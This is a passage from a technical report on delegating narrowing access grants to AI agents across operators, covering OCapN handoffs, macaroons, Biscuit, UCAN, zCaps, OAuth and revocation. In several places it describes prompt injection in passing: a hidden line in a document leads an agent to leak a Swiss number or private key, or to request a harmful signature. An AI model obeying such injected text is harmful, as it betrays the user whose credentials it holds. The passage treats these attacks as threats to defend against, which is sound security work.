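Miller and Shapiro's answer to Boebert required the platform to keep references separate from data. A shared kernel can do this, but a Swiss number is data. A correctly working vat hides the number from Bob behind the proxy. Whoever runs vat B can still read it from the machine's memory and send it elsewhere, so vat A has to treat vat B and all its objects as a single party.

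### Delivering the first reference

Alice could introduce Bob to Carol because vat A already had connections to both of their vats. A new vat has no connections, so it has to get its first reference some other way.

In E, an object with the necessary authority can ask its vat to write out a reference as a string beginning `captp://`, which contains the same three items. Miller suggests that the person running vat C could read the string over the phone to the person running vat A, or send it by encrypted e-mail. Pluribus can't protect the string in transit. Every cryptographic system has this problem, because people must exchange the first key or secret over some earlier channel.

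### CapTP and certificates for a third machine

CapTP, the Capability Transport Protocol, is the part of Pluribus that carries messages between objects. Developers later wrote several versions that couldn't communicate with one another. The group behind OCapN, the Object Capability Network, is trying to unify them. Its main members include the Spritely Institute, a US non-profit, and Agoric, a company that works on JavaScript and blockchains.

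In current versions of CapTP, two machines that open a session give each shared object a whole number. Lemmer-Webber, in *What is CapTP, and what does it enable?*, contrasts this with capability systems that use long certificates or web addresses for every reference. The number 5 might refer to the object Carol in the session between machines A and C, and to something else in another session. KeyKOS programs also referred to capabilities by slot number, but a shared kernel kept their table, whereas in CapTP each operator's machine keeps the table for its own objects.

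Because the numbers belong to one session, A can't introduce B to Carol by sending B the number 5. A could instead create a local object that forwards B's messages to Carol and returns the answers, but then A would have to stay online, every message would travel further, and A could read all of them.

*3-vat/machine handoffs, certificates only, no handoff tables required* (Lemmer-Webber, December 2020) proposed using a certificate instead. A signs a statement telling C that B may also use an object, identified by the number under which C exported it to A. A sends the statement to B, and B presents it to C. The certificate also identifies the session between A and C. Otherwise, if A or C restarted from an old backup, C might give B whatever object now had that number.

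The proposal acknowledged a weakness in that B could see the object's number in the certificate and guess from it how long A and C had been connected. Lemmer-Webber suggested encrypting the certificate so that only C could read it. Another developer pointed out that A might drop its own reference before B presented the certificate, in which case C could delete Carol as no longer needed. Lemmer-Webber fixed this by having A keep its reference until C confirmed the handoff.

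The OCapN drafts now use a different arrangement, which capOS's *Research* (2026) summarises. A deposits the reference with C as a "gift", under an identifier A chooses, and B uses A's certificate to withdraw it. C can complete the handoff whether the deposit or B's request arrives first.

The certificate names B's key for its session with A. According to *Comparing OCapN and CapnWeb* (kumavis, 2025), only B can redeem the certificate, even if others see it, and B can use it only once. This gives stronger protection than a Swiss number, which works for anyone who learns it.

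In GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2024), Lemmer-Webber insisted that handoffs didn't rely on shared secrets and complained that developers at Agoric kept objecting that they did. Another participant pointed out that each machine still had to keep its signing key private. The two statements are compatible because a signing key never leaves its owner and so isn't a shared secret, unlike a Swiss number, which both sides of a connection must know.

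### Handing over Ana's contract

To start the job, the document store gives Ana a string called a sturdyref, which is OCapN's version of the `captp://` string:

`ocapn://<store's key>.<transport>/s/<Swiss number>`

*Transport* is the kind of network connection to use. Ana passes the string to her assistant, whose software connects to the store and exchanges the Swiss number for a live reference to the contract. In Goblins, Spritely's programming system, the software does this by calling the `enliven` method, which Spritely Institute's *Using the CapTP API* describes.

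Anyone with a copy of the string can do the same. Operator A's software should therefore keep it out of the model's conversation, where a prompt injection could persuade the model to repeat it. The rest of the handoff would go like this:

1. The assistant asks the store for a read-only facet of the contract. The store creates one and returns a reference to it.
2. The assistant deposits that reference with the store as a gift.
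3. The assistant signs a certificate for the gift that names the translation agent's key, and sends it to operator B with the request to translate.
4. B's machine opens a session with the store. It adds its own signed statement to the certificate and presents both.
5. The store checks the two signatures, the sessions they refer to and the named receiver. It also checks that B hasn't already used the certificate.
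6. The store gives B a reference to the facet, with a new number for their session, and B calls `read()`.

Tallon points out in *OCapN*, a talk from February 2026, that after a handoff A can go offline and B and C can continue. B could therefore work on the contract overnight while Ana's assistant is switched off. The store would also receive B's requests in a separate session, so it could distinguish them from Ana's, which it couldn't do if she had shared her login.

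These benefits depend on which machine the facet is on. If operator A had written its own read-only facet and passed B a reference to it, the facet would be on A's machine, and every read would have to go through A. For B to read without going through A, the store has to offer a method that creates the read-only facet on the store's machine.

The gift also helps keep messages in order. Suppose the assistant saves a corrected contract just before depositing the gift. OCapN requires each connection to deliver messages in the order they were sent, and B can't withdraw the gift before the store has it, so the store receives the correction before B's first request to read.

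OCapN doesn't guarantee all of Miller's properties by itself. It can run over several kinds of connection, including Tor, WebSockets and libp2p (a toolkit for connecting machines directly). According to capOS, the drafts require a connection to stop outsiders from inserting messages but treat encryption only as desirable. An outsider who watched an unencrypted handoff couldn't redeem Ana's certificate, but could read the contract when the store sent it to B. They could also copy the Swiss number when the assistant first used the sturdyref.

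The store has to keep the facet for as long as B may use it. OCapN machines report when they have finished with a reference, so the store can delete an object once nobody needs it. But if B never reports that it has finished, it can make the store keep objects indefinitely. Machines also cannot detect a loop in which objects on two machines refer to each other and nothing else uses either one. According to capOS, CapTP leaves memory limits to whoever builds the system.

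### Sending messages to results that don't exist yet

With promise pipelining, a program can send a message to the result of an earlier request before that result exists. In an example from Tallon, a program asks another machine to build a car factory, make a car there and drive it:

```
to object 5:  make-factory   (call the result answer 2)
to answer 2:  make-car       (call the result answer 3)
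to answer 3:  drive          (send back the result)
```

The program sends all three messages at once and gets one reply, which is either the result or an error. If a round trip to the other machine takes a tenth of a second, the total network delay is a tenth of a second instead of three tenths. In Ana's job, B could send its first `read()` while the store was still checking the certificate.

Pipelining also makes least authority more practical. capOS notes that when each step requires a round trip, developers tend to replace many small objects with one large service that takes path names. A caller then needs access to the whole service, as `cp` needed access to all of the user's files.

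### Cap'n Proto and calls that go through the middle

Cap'n Proto is a system for calling objects on other machines that also descends from E. It has references and pipelining like OCapN's. Unlike OCapN, it requires developers to define the types of all messages in advance. kumavis lists its features in four levels:

1. References to objects, and promise pipelining.
2. Persistent capabilities, which a program can save and use in a later session.
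3. Three-way interactions, which include introducing two machines to each other.
4. Checks that two references lead to the same object.

An implementation may stop before level 3, as an early version of the OCaml library *capnp-rpc* did. According to its documentation, if Alice passed Carol an object on Bob's machine, the messages between Carol and Bob would go through Alice. Carol could avoid this by asking Bob for a persistent reference and connecting directly.

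Cap'n Web, a related system for browsers, had the same limitation in October 2025, although its developers were considering three-way support. If the store used either system, operator B could still get read-only access to the contract. But without three-way introduction, operator A would have to relay the text, which would slow its delivery and let A read it.

### OCapN in 2026

OCapN is still a set of drafts. Tallon's 2023 *Introducing OCapN, interoperable capabilities over the network* described three specifications and a plan to submit them to a standards body such as the IETF or W3C once the group agreed on a first version. In the February 2026 talk, Tallon said the group was still meeting monthly to work on them. There were implementations in Racket, Guile, JavaScript and Dart, and a shared test suite.

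The drafts are still changing in ways that stop programs from working together. Goblins 0.18.0, released in April 2026, can't communicate over OCapN with applications built on earlier versions. Thompson and Lemmer-Webber also report in *Spritely Goblins v0.18.0* that they fixed a "signing oracle", a flaw that lets an attacker get a program to sign data the attacker chooses, in the code that authenticates machines over WebSockets. The flaw was in one implementation, not in the protocol's design. But where signatures replace the kernel, such a bug is as serious as a kernel bug on a single machine.

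Independent implementations are some evidence that the drafts are clear enough to use. Alexander Bondarenko's Haskell version passed the test suite in 2023. In July 2026, another developer reported in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) that a new implementation had passed it and was being tested with Goblins. These tests show that programs follow the drafts, but not that the drafts can withstand a hostile machine. The proofs by Swasey and colleagues don't show this either, because they cover programs within a single language. Lemmer-Webber wrote that the handoff design had received some review from other developers and needed more.

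### Use with AI agents

OCapN's developers offer example programs that are made for people. In August 2026, Lemmer-Webber told GNU Guix's channel that the two main ones were Goblin Chat and Brassica Chat. Spritely Institute's *News Archive* also describes its file-sharing program, GoblinShare, as a demonstration. These examples show that CapTP can save work. Lemmer-Webber wrote the rules for one chat program in about 250 lines and first ran it in a single process, and it then worked across a network because CapTP handled the connections. But a chat program doesn't choose its own actions or obey instructions hidden in a document, as an AI agent might.

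For AI agents, the evidence consists of demonstrations of the parts and proposals for combining them. Endo's demonstration could run an agent as a confined guest, and Endo also has an OCapN package, which capOS describes as unfinished. *A Capability-Oriented Intent Routing Protocol* (Verma, 2026) proposes a separate protocol for calls between machines that are identified by their keys and belong to different trust domains. Agent software could run on top of it. The proposal is an individual submission to the IETF, not an adopted standard or a report of a working system.

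An agent could use OCapN with an existing model. Operator B's software could hold the proxy for the contract and offer the model a tool that calls `read()`, so the model would never see a key or a Swiss number. But all three operators in Ana's job would have to run compatible versions of the protocol, and the store would have to offer each document as a separate object.

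## How do signed tokens carry a narrowing grant through a chain of operators?

OCapN can give operator B a live reference to Ana's contract, but only if all three operators run compatible versions of a protocol that is still changing. A signed token is simpler to adopt because it is a piece of data that states a grant and can travel in an ordinary web request. Each party can add restrictions before passing the token on, and the document store checks the token and its restrictions when someone uses it.

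### A grant that can only shrink

Think of a grant as the set of requests it allows. Suppose the store's original grant to Ana allows the set G₀, and the parties who pass it on state grants G₁, G₂ and so on. The usable grant after *n* steps is

Aₙ = G₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so a request belongs to Aₙ only if every grant in the chain allows it. Another step can remove requests from the set or leave it unchanged, but can't add any:

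Aₙ ⊆ Aₙ₋₁

Kuri (2025), in *Vouchsafe*, a design for checking such chains without a network, makes this intersection a basic requirement.

Suppose Ana lets the assistant read and write in one folder until 20:00, and the assistant lets B read the contract until midnight. Some schemes give B the intersection of the two grants, so B can read the contract until 20:00. Others reject the whole chain if any step's grant exceeds the one before it, as AGENTCAP's delegation rule does within a single operator's system.

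The formula covers one request at a time, so it can't limit a total. If the assistant gives each of two translators permission to take a payment of up to 40 euros, both payments are in the set and Ana can lose 80 euros. The formula also covers one chain at a time, so a party that holds two chains can use both.

### A macaroon worked by hand

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The name plays on cookies, the small tokens that websites use to recognise a visitor. The paper criticises cookies because they are easy to steal and carry broad authority.

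A macaroon depends on a keyed hash, written H(key, message), which is a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string of fixed length. Anyone with the key can compute this string quickly, but someone without it can't work out the key from the string or find the string for a new message.

The store chooses a secret key *k* and keeps it. To issue Ana's macaroon, it hashes an identifier under *k*:

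```
identifier = "Ana's folder, job 17"
s0 = H(k, identifier)
```

Ana receives the identifier and `s0`. Before passing the macaroon to her assistant, she adds a caveat, which is a condition that every request must meet. She uses `s0` as the key for the next hash:

```
caveat 1 = "file is contract"
s1 = H(s0, caveat 1)
```

The assistant gets the identifier, caveat 1 and `s1`, but not `s0`. It then adds a caveat of its own for operator B:

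```
caveat 2 = "action is read"
s2 = H(s1, caveat 2)
```

B gets the identifier, both caveats and `s2`. When B presents them, the store recomputes `s0`, `s1` and `s2`, starting from *k*, and compares its `s2` with B's. If they match, the store checks the request against both caveats.

B can add a third caveat by computing H(`s2`, caveat 3), without asking anyone. But to remove caveat 2 so that it can change the contract, B would have to present the identifier, caveat 1 and `s1`. B has only `s2` and can't recover `s1` from it, because `s1` was the key used to compute `s2`. If B deletes caveat 2 and presents `s2`, the store computes `s1`, finds that it doesn't match `s2` and refuses the request. Rewording or reordering the caveats fails for the same reason. The protection depends on each party passing on only the latest result. If the assistant also sent `s1`, B could drop caveat 2.

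The store needs *k* to check a macaroon, and anyone with *k* can also create one. Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that every verifier is a potential forger. This does little harm in Ana's job because only the store checks the token. If operator C hired another company to serve its downloads, that company would also need *k* and could use it to forge a grant to any of Ana's documents.

Prakash also argues that caveats are too simple to express time limits or budgets. This seems too strong, because a service can interpret any condition its programmers have written code for. Madden (2024) describes using macaroons with OAuth, the web's usual system for granting access. Caveats on these macaroons set expiry times, and the earliest time applies. But separate companies must first agree on what a caveat means, and Madden gives the lack of a standard as one reason not to use macaroons.

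### Biscuit, UCAN and zCaps

Public-key signatures prevent verifiers from forging tokens. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.

Biscuit applies this to the macaroon's design. The hosting company Clever Cloud created Biscuit, which became an Eclipse Foundation project in 2025. A token is a series of signed blocks. According to Biscuit's documentation, each signature covers the block's content and the public key for the next block. The private key that matches the newest public key travels with the token. To add a restriction, the holder writes it in a new block with a new public key, signs the block with the current private key, and passes on the token with only the new private key. A receiver who removes the last block can't use the remaining token, because they don't have the earlier private key it requires.

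A caveat in a macaroon is just a string of bytes, and each service has to design its own way of writing and testing conditions. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) calls this challenging for users, and explains that the company chose a logic language based on Datalog instead. One of Prakash's examples is

`check if budget($b), $b <= 50;`

The checks in every block must succeed, which produces the intersection in the formula. The language can also express roles and hierarchies. But the verifier has to evaluate rules someone else wrote, and Prakash warns that a hostile token could use up the verifier's processor time.

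UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network) and zCaps (Authorization Capabilities) use a separate signed certificate for each step in the chain. Each certificate describes the grant and contains the receiver's public key or an identifier for it. The receiver can sign a request to use the grant, or sign another certificate that passes on part of it. Nobody can remove a certificate from the middle of the chain, because the next one would then be signed by someone with no authority to pass on.

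*Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026) explains that signed token formats describe grants differently. A zCap contains a web address and a list of allowed actions. The next zCap in the chain may keep the address or extend its path, for example from `/bars/123` to `/bars/123/bazzes/456`. Every zCap that someone passes on must have an expiry time, and the whole chain travels with the request.

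A UCAN contains a command and can set conditions on its arguments. A grant of `/crud` covers `/crud/read` but not `/stack/pop`. A request can refer to certificates by identifiers computed from their contents, and the verifier can fetch them from a local store or the network.

The zCap rule suits Ana's documents, because the assistant can narrow access from a folder to one file by extending the address. It suits payments less well. A UCAN condition could limit a payment to 40 euros, but the payment service and the person writing the condition would still have to agree on what to call the amount, because neither scheme defines a shared vocabulary for such conditions.

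In the version of UCAN that Zagidulin and Caballero describe, certificates can refer to earlier ones without copying them, and a public key can serve as an identifier that needs no lookup. Prakash criticises UCAN for nesting tokens inside one another, which makes their size grow with the square of the number of steps, and for depending on blockchains to look up identities, but neither criticism applies to this version.

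### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

A bearer token works for anyone who holds a copy. Macaroons are normally bearer tokens, and so are Biscuits that carry the private key for their next block. UCANs and zCaps are key-bound, so a copy is useless to someone who can't sign requests with the right private key.

Zagidulin and Caballero consider bearer tokens dangerous at any layer of a system for agents. They worry mainly about theft, because a thief can use a copied token as its owner would, and copies often end up in logs and in the text that agents' models read. They also describe how people commonly paste an access token into an agent's prompt so that the agent can act as them. This has the same drawbacks as Ana sharing her store login.

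With a key-bound token, the private key is the secret to protect. An agent is a poor place to keep it, because a clever prompt may get the agent to reveal it. Zagidulin and Caballero therefore recommend that a more predictable component outside the agent hold the key and sign for the agent. The UCAN and zCap specifications leave this choice to whoever deploys them.

If operator A follows this advice, a line hidden in the contract can't make the assistant give away the key, but it could still make the assistant request a signature on a harmful action. A component that signs everything it receives would sign that too, so operator A also needs something that checks the content of each call, such as AGENTCAP's gateway.

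### OAuth in MCP

MCP uses OAuth 2.1 as its optional authorization layer. OAuth lets someone give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. Ana would sign in at an authorization server run by the document store and approve the assistant's request for access. The server would then issue an access token, which the assistant would present with each request to the store. The token usually describes its grant with scopes, labels like "read documents" whose meaning the server defines.

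OAuth 2.1 is still a draft, now in its seventh year. Zagidulin and Caballero note that an up-to-date OAuth 2.0 system already comes close to meeting it. The draft removes a login method in which users typed their password into the application. It also requires PKCE, which stops a thief from exchanging an intercepted sign-in code for a token. It recommends key-bound tokens but doesn't require them, and most systems still issue bearer tokens. DPoP is one way to bind a token to a key, and it has the application sign each request's method and address.

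Many tool operators hadn't adopted any of these methods in 2025. Prakash reports that the security firm Knostic scanned about 2,000 MCP servers that year and found none with authentication. That may have improved since.

Sign-in covers the step from Ana to her assistant. To pass access on to B, OAuth has an extension called token exchange. The assistant sends its token to the store's authorization server and asks for a narrower one for the translation agent. If the server agrees, the new token might contain

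```
{
  "sub":   "Ana",
  "scope": "read:contract",
  "act":   { "sub": "translation agent",
             "act": { "sub": "Ana's assistant" } }
}
```

The outer `sub` is the user. The `act` field identifies the party now acting for her, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the previous one. Prakash claims that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. Zagidulin and Caballero disagree because the `act` field can hold that record, but they know of no deployment that exposes it. So in practice, Ana would depend on the store's server to keep the history and show it to her.

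Only the server can sign the new token, so it has to take part in every step. That is a small burden inside one company, but in Ana's job, operator C's server would have to be running whenever A or B wanted to pass something on, and it would have to recognise software from both companies. If B hired a legal-terms checker, B would have to apply to C for another token, and C would learn whom B had hired. Prakash adds that one organisation can't verify another's tokens unless the two have first set up a federation agreement.

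The server can also refuse a step that looks wrong, apply its latest policy and keep one log of every grant.

### The Decentralized Identity Foundation's comparison

Zagidulin and Caballero edited their evaluation for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops identity standards. The working group reached consensus on it on 17 November 2026. At the start of December, it still needed approval from the Foundation's steering committee. It covers OAuth, zCaps and UCAN, along with five other specifications:

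- AAuth is a draft by one of OAuth's co-authors. Agents sign every request, and a Person Server chosen by the user can approve each step of a task.
- KYA-OS ("Know Your Agent Operating System") is the Foundation's own extension of zCaps. It adds support for MCP and identity documents for agents and the people behind them.
- Cedar is a policy language from Amazon. A service evaluates rules that permit or forbid a request, and there is no token to pass on.
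- AuthZEN is a standard way for software to ask a policy server whether to allow a request.
- dSD-JWT is an early draft that lets the holder of a signed credential append further steps to it.

The next table lists what a party must be able to reach at each stage, leaving aside checks for withdrawn grants.

| Specification | To pass a grant on | To check a request |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Authorization server | Nothing for self-contained tokens once the server's keys are stored; otherwise the authorization server |
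| AAuth | Person Server | Nothing while stored keys are current |
| zCaps | Nothing | Nothing, unless a key needs looking up |
| UCAN | Nothing | Any store that holds missing certificates |
| KYA-OS | Nothing | The registry that holds the chain |
| Cedar | Policy store | Nothing once the policies are loaded |
| AuthZEN | Not defined | Policy server, which may be local |
| dSD-JWT | Nothing | Nothing once the issuer's key is stored |

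Zagidulin and Caballero scored each specification on seven required criteria. The table below gives their verdicts on all of these except revocation, and on proof that the caller holds a key, which they count as desirable.

| Specification | Narrows grants | Separates agent from responsible party | Resists confused deputy | Expresses policies | Supports chains | Works across organisations | Proves key possession |
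|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Through the server only | Yes, if clients use private keys | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes | Optional |
| AAuth | Partial | Yes | Yes in three of four modes | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| zCaps | Yes | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UCAN | Yes | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KYA-OS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
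| Cedar | Partial | Yes | No | Yes, except for non-binding requests | No | Partial | No |
| AuthZEN | No | Partial | No | Partial | No | No | No |
| dSD-JWT | No | Partial | Partial | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An application from one company often uses an account at another, and OAuth handles that well. The problems in Ana's job begin when the application has to pass its access to a third company.

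The choice of criteria favours capability systems. One contributor, Alan Karp, also edited the Foundation's companion report, which argues for checking whether a request is authorised instead of who sent it. The criteria come largely from Marc Stiegler's list of seven aspects of sharing. Zagidulin and Caballero dropped one of these, the ability to combine grants from several sources, because every capability system passes it easily. They replaced it with resistance to confused deputies, which capability systems pass by design. Cedar also does well on combining grants, so the change replaced one of its good marks with a bad one.

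Zagidulin and Caballero also reached these verdicts mostly by reading specifications, not by attacking working systems. Still, they criticise their own side too, marking down the Foundation's KYA-OS for relying on a registry, and they conclude that no specification is complete. UCAN and zCaps have a place for policies but no common language for writing them. Cedar provides such a language, and its tools can prove that one set of rules allows nothing that another forbids. A party could use this to check that a complicated grant is narrower than its parent, but no standard yet connects Cedar to either scheme.

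AAuth deliberately drops the rule that grants can only shrink, so when one agent calls another, the second agent's access doesn't have to be a subset of the first's. Instead, the Person Server checks each step against the user's overall task, which AAuth's draft describes as more flexible. The intersection rule still leaves some flexibility, because it only limits what B can do with Ana's grant. If B's translator needs a legal dictionary that Ana's assistant can't open, B can use its own subscription under a separate chain. AAuth's approach is more useful when the task turns out to need more of Ana's own files, such as the annex, but then everyone depends on the Person Server's decisions and on its being online.

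### AIP's tests

Prakash's AIP (Agent Identity Protocol) adds identities and MCP support to Biscuit. It also has a simpler signed token for grants that nobody will pass on. In one example, an orchestrating agent may use any tool and spend up to $5.00. It lets a research agent search, browse and spend up to $0.50. The research agent then lets a short-lived helper search and spend up to $0.10. The helper appends a record that it finished the work and spent $0.03.

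These limits apply to each token separately. AIP doesn't add up what several helpers spend, so the surrounding software has to do that.

Prakash measured the overhead on one laptop:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a token after five delegations | 2,196 bytes in Python, 2,448 in Rust |
| Time to check that token | 0.447 ms in Python, 0.745 ms in Rust |
| MCP call without authentication | 0.301 ms |
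| Time added to the call by a simple token | 0.222 ms |
| Time added to the call by a chained token | 0.180 ms |
| Time added to a two-agent task with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms |

The cryptography clearly takes little time compared with running a language model. All the software ran on one machine, so the tests provide little evidence about delays between companies, such as the time to fetch another operator's identity document. Prakash also didn't compare AIP with a working OAuth system, and names that as a next step.

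In the security tests, AIP rejected all 600 attacks, made up of six types repeated 100 times each, including using a forbidden tool and altering a token. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six types. It missed attempts to delegate too many times and to delegate without giving a reason, but both break rules that AIP itself introduced. The tests show that the software follows its own specification, but they give little evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who looks for a way around it.

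AIP also leaves a stolen token usable until it expires. Prakash relies on encrypted connections and lifetimes of under an hour to limit the damage. An AIP token is still too close to a bearer token by Zagidulin and Caballero's standard.

### InterSAGE's identity cards

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the agent's identity instead of the grant. A global registry signs a card for each agent. The card ties the agent to its developer, code, operator and runtime setting, and lists the maximum permissions the agent can ever have. A separate component holds the agent's private key, as Zagidulin and Caballero recommend. Depending on the security level, the key is kept in a protected file, the operating system's key store or a secure hardware enclave.

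When agents A and B start a session, their permissions are

S(session) = S(policy) ∩ S(A) ∩ S(B)

S(A) and S(B) are the limits on the two cards, and S(policy) is what the responding agent's own policy allows. A mistake in that policy can't extend the session beyond either card's limits.

This intersection serves a different purpose from the one in a delegation chain. The cards list general permissions, such as reading files or using the network, so they can't limit B to reading only Ana's contract. InterSAGE lets an agent create a child with a narrower card, but the child must belong to the same customer account or organisation, so Ana's assistant couldn't issue such a card to operator B's translator.

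Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave performance tests to later publications, so there are no measured overheads to compare with AIP's. Their security argument assumes that the registry is honest and that an attacker can't access the component holding the keys.

### Who answers for a misused grant?

Zou and colleagues give the main objection to relying on capabilities alone: "Without verified identity, every other security property is built on air." A chain of UCANs or zCaps shows which key passed a grant to which other key, but not which company owns a key or whether it belongs to a person or an agent. This is why Zagidulin and Caballero rate both schemes only "partial" for accountability.

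Bucci and colleagues reply that each person in the chain only has to know the next one. Suppose Alice gives access to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Dave, who misuses it. Alice can see that the request came through her grant to Bob, so she holds Bob responsible. Bob traces the request to his grant to Carol, and Carol traces it to her grant to Dave.

They also question how useful an agent's identity would be. If a driver hits another car, the victim cares who was driving and has little use for the car's serial number. An agent may exist for only a few seconds and can't pay damages, and its owner can start an identical one. Responsibility lies with whoever gave the agent its task, or perhaps with the company that supplied the agent or its model.

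Access lists can leave an even worse record. If Bob asks Alice to add Carol to the list for a file, the log shows that Alice made the change but not that Bob asked for it. If Carol later misuses the file, Alice may not know who Carol is.

The reply works well for Ana, who has an agreement with operator A, which has one with B. It works less well if an operator in the middle goes out of business or refuses to say whom it hired. It also does little for someone outside the chain, such as the other party to Ana's contract, whose details B might leak. That person has no agreement with any of the operators and would have to persuade each one in turn to identify the next.

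KYA-OS tries to solve this by naming a responsible party at the start of the chain and having the verifier check it. But Zagidulin and Caballero found that its documents define this party inconsistently. One defines it as the person or company accountable for the agent, and another as the owner of the resource. In Ana's job, the responsible party could be Ana or operator A under the first definition, and could be the document store under the second if its server issues the grant.

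Adding more identity information to a chain also reduces privacy. None of the eight specifications hides the parties in a chain from the service that checks it. Zagidulin and Caballero suggest using a new identifier for each grant and storing its link to a real name separately, where an auditor can find it. Even a complete record has limits as evidence. If a hidden line in the contract misleads the translation agent, the agent's valid signature will show who acted but not who wrote the line.

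### Ana's chain written out

Suppose the document store accepts zCaps, and Ana has put the contract in a folder for this job. Her assistant passes access to B's translation agent, which passes some of it to a short-lived agent that checks legal terms. Each agent has its own key, held by a separate signing component. At 14:00 the chain looks like this:

```
Store's record:   /ana/ belongs to Ana's key

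Certificate 1:    Ana -> assistant
                  /ana/job17/             read, write    until 20:00

Certificate 2:    assistant -> translator
                  /ana/job17/contract     read           until 18:00

Certificate 3:    translator -> checker
                  /ana/job17/contract     read           until 14:10
```

The intersection of the three grants is permission to read the contract until 14:10. At 14:05, the checker sends a signed request to read it, with all three certificates attached. The store then does the following:

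1. It looks up the owner of `/ana/` in its own records and confirms that Ana's key signed certificate 1.
2. It confirms that the assistant's key signed certificate 2 and the translator's key signed certificate 3.
3. It compares each certificate with the one before. The address must be the same or longer, the actions no broader and the expiry time no later.
4. It confirms that the checker's key signed the request.
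5. It confirms that the request is to read the contract, that the time is before 14:10, and that nobody has withdrawn a certificate.

All five checks succeed, and the store sends the text. It doesn't need accounts for the assistant, the translator or the checker, and none of them had to contact the store to pass the grant on. If the checker asks for another document or tries to change the contract, the store refuses. It also refuses if the translator wrote 21:00 in certificate 3, because that is later than the 18:00 in certificate 2. Someone who finds the certificates in a log can't use them without the checker's key.

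A zCap covers only one address, so the translator needs another chain to save its work. That chain also starts with Ana and ends with permission to write to `/ana/job17/translation`.

The payment needs a third chain, which the payment service would check. The zCap format allows extra conditions, but current systems don't use them. KYA-OS defines a condition called `MaxAmount`, which could set the limit at 40 euros. The limit would apply to each request, so the payment service would also have to record the first payment and refuse a second.

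## Can a grant be withdrawn once another operator holds it?

At 14:05, Ana decides that the translator should no longer have access to her contract. Operator B's machines hold a signed certificate that grants access until 18:00, and she can't delete it from them. She can wait for it to expire, or she can try to make the document store reject it when B next presents it.

### Three kinds of revocation

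People use "revocation" for cutting a forwarding object, marking a signed token as void, and letting a short-lived token expire. Each method depends on different parties being online.

Disabling a forwarding object, such as a Caretaker, makes B's next request fail. If the object runs on the store's machine, Ana's assistant has to reach the store to disable it. If it runs on operator A's machine, A can disable it without contacting anyone, but B can read only while A is online.

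The signatures on B's copy of a signed token stay valid after Ana changes her mind, so someone has to record the withdrawal somewhere the store checks. With zCaps, the format of Ana's certificates, that place is the store itself. Anyone whose key appears in the chain can send a certificate to the store's revocation address, and the store then refuses that certificate and everything derived from it. Because these certificates expire, the store can eventually delete the record.

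A grant with an expiry time ends without anyone sending a message, but the issuer has to choose that time in advance. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can outlive its task or expire before the task is finished. Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals, and people who have to approve too many of them tend to give broad standing approvals instead.

| Method | Who must be reachable | Who learns of the withdrawal, and when |
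|---|---|---|
| Cutting a forwarding object | The machine that runs the object | That machine's operator at once; B when its next request fails |
| Marking a token void | Whoever keeps the record, both when someone withdraws the grant and when the store checks it | The store when it next consults the record; B when its next request fails |
| Letting a token expire | Nobody, if the parties' clocks agree | Everyone who can read the token, from the start |

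### The Foundation's findings on revocation

In their comparison for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Zagidulin and Caballero found that "Revocation is online in every column". Under every specification, someone has to reach a particular server or store to record a withdrawal or find out about one. The specifications differ in who keeps the record and what happens when nobody can reach it.

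An OAuth authorization server can revoke a token, but a service that checks tokens locally will keep accepting it until it expires. The service could instead check each token with the authorization server, but then every request would depend on that server. In AAuth, too, access continues until the token expires if no revocation message reaches the service.

In KYA-OS, each issuer in a chain publishes a status list with one bit per certificate. The verifier checks the list for every step, starting from the root, and treats a certificate as revoked if it can't reach the list. The work grows with the number of steps and issuers. KYA-OS doesn't let the receiver of a grant revoke it, so a receiver that suspects its key has been stolen has to ask a party above it in the chain to revoke the grant. UCAN and zCaps let the receiver revoke it directly.

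In UCAN, a withdrawal is a signed command that machines can pass from neighbour to neighbour or put in a shared lookup table. The specification doesn't define what happens when a network split stops the command from getting through.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of tokens that agents pass on offline. It suggests, among other things, notifying services of withdrawals in near real time. Services then don't have to wait for their next check to learn of a withdrawal, but they still need a rule for what to do if a notice never arrives.

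### Withdrawing one link in a chain

Suppose the translator has passed access to the legal-terms checker, and Ana's lawyer has separately given the same checker access to the contract. If the assistant now withdraws its grant to the translator, the translator should lose access and the checker should keep it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose access as

T = reach(G) − reach(G − e)

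Here *G* is the graph of all grants, *e* is the withdrawn grant, and reach gives the agents with an unbroken chain from an original source of authority. *T* therefore contains the agents that had a chain before the withdrawal and have none after it.

Cancelling everything below the withdrawn grant would wrongly cut off the checker. If the lawyer had never been involved, cancelling only the grants in operator A's own records could wrongly leave the checker with access, because B hired the checker and A may have no record of it. In a replay of 500 recorded runs of agent workflows, Liu and colleagues' rule preserved access in all 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid grant but would have lost access if everything below the withdrawn grant had been cancelled.

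Software must also evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. If the assistant and the lawyer both withdraw their grants, a program that evaluates each withdrawal separately will find both times that the checker still has the other grant.

A store that verifies a complete chain with each request gets the right result without calculating *T*, because the checker can present the lawyer's chain. The calculation is more useful to operators that must decide which running agents to stop. Liu and colleagues leave delivering notices to other software, so an operator that hasn't received a notice will still work from an outdated graph.

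### How long a withdrawn grant keeps working

If a token stops working only when it expires, it will keep working for a while after Ana withdraws the grant. For a token that lasts *L* seconds, this will be *L*/2 seconds on average if she is equally likely to withdraw the grant at any moment in that time, and nearly *L* seconds if she withdraws it just after the issuer signs the token.

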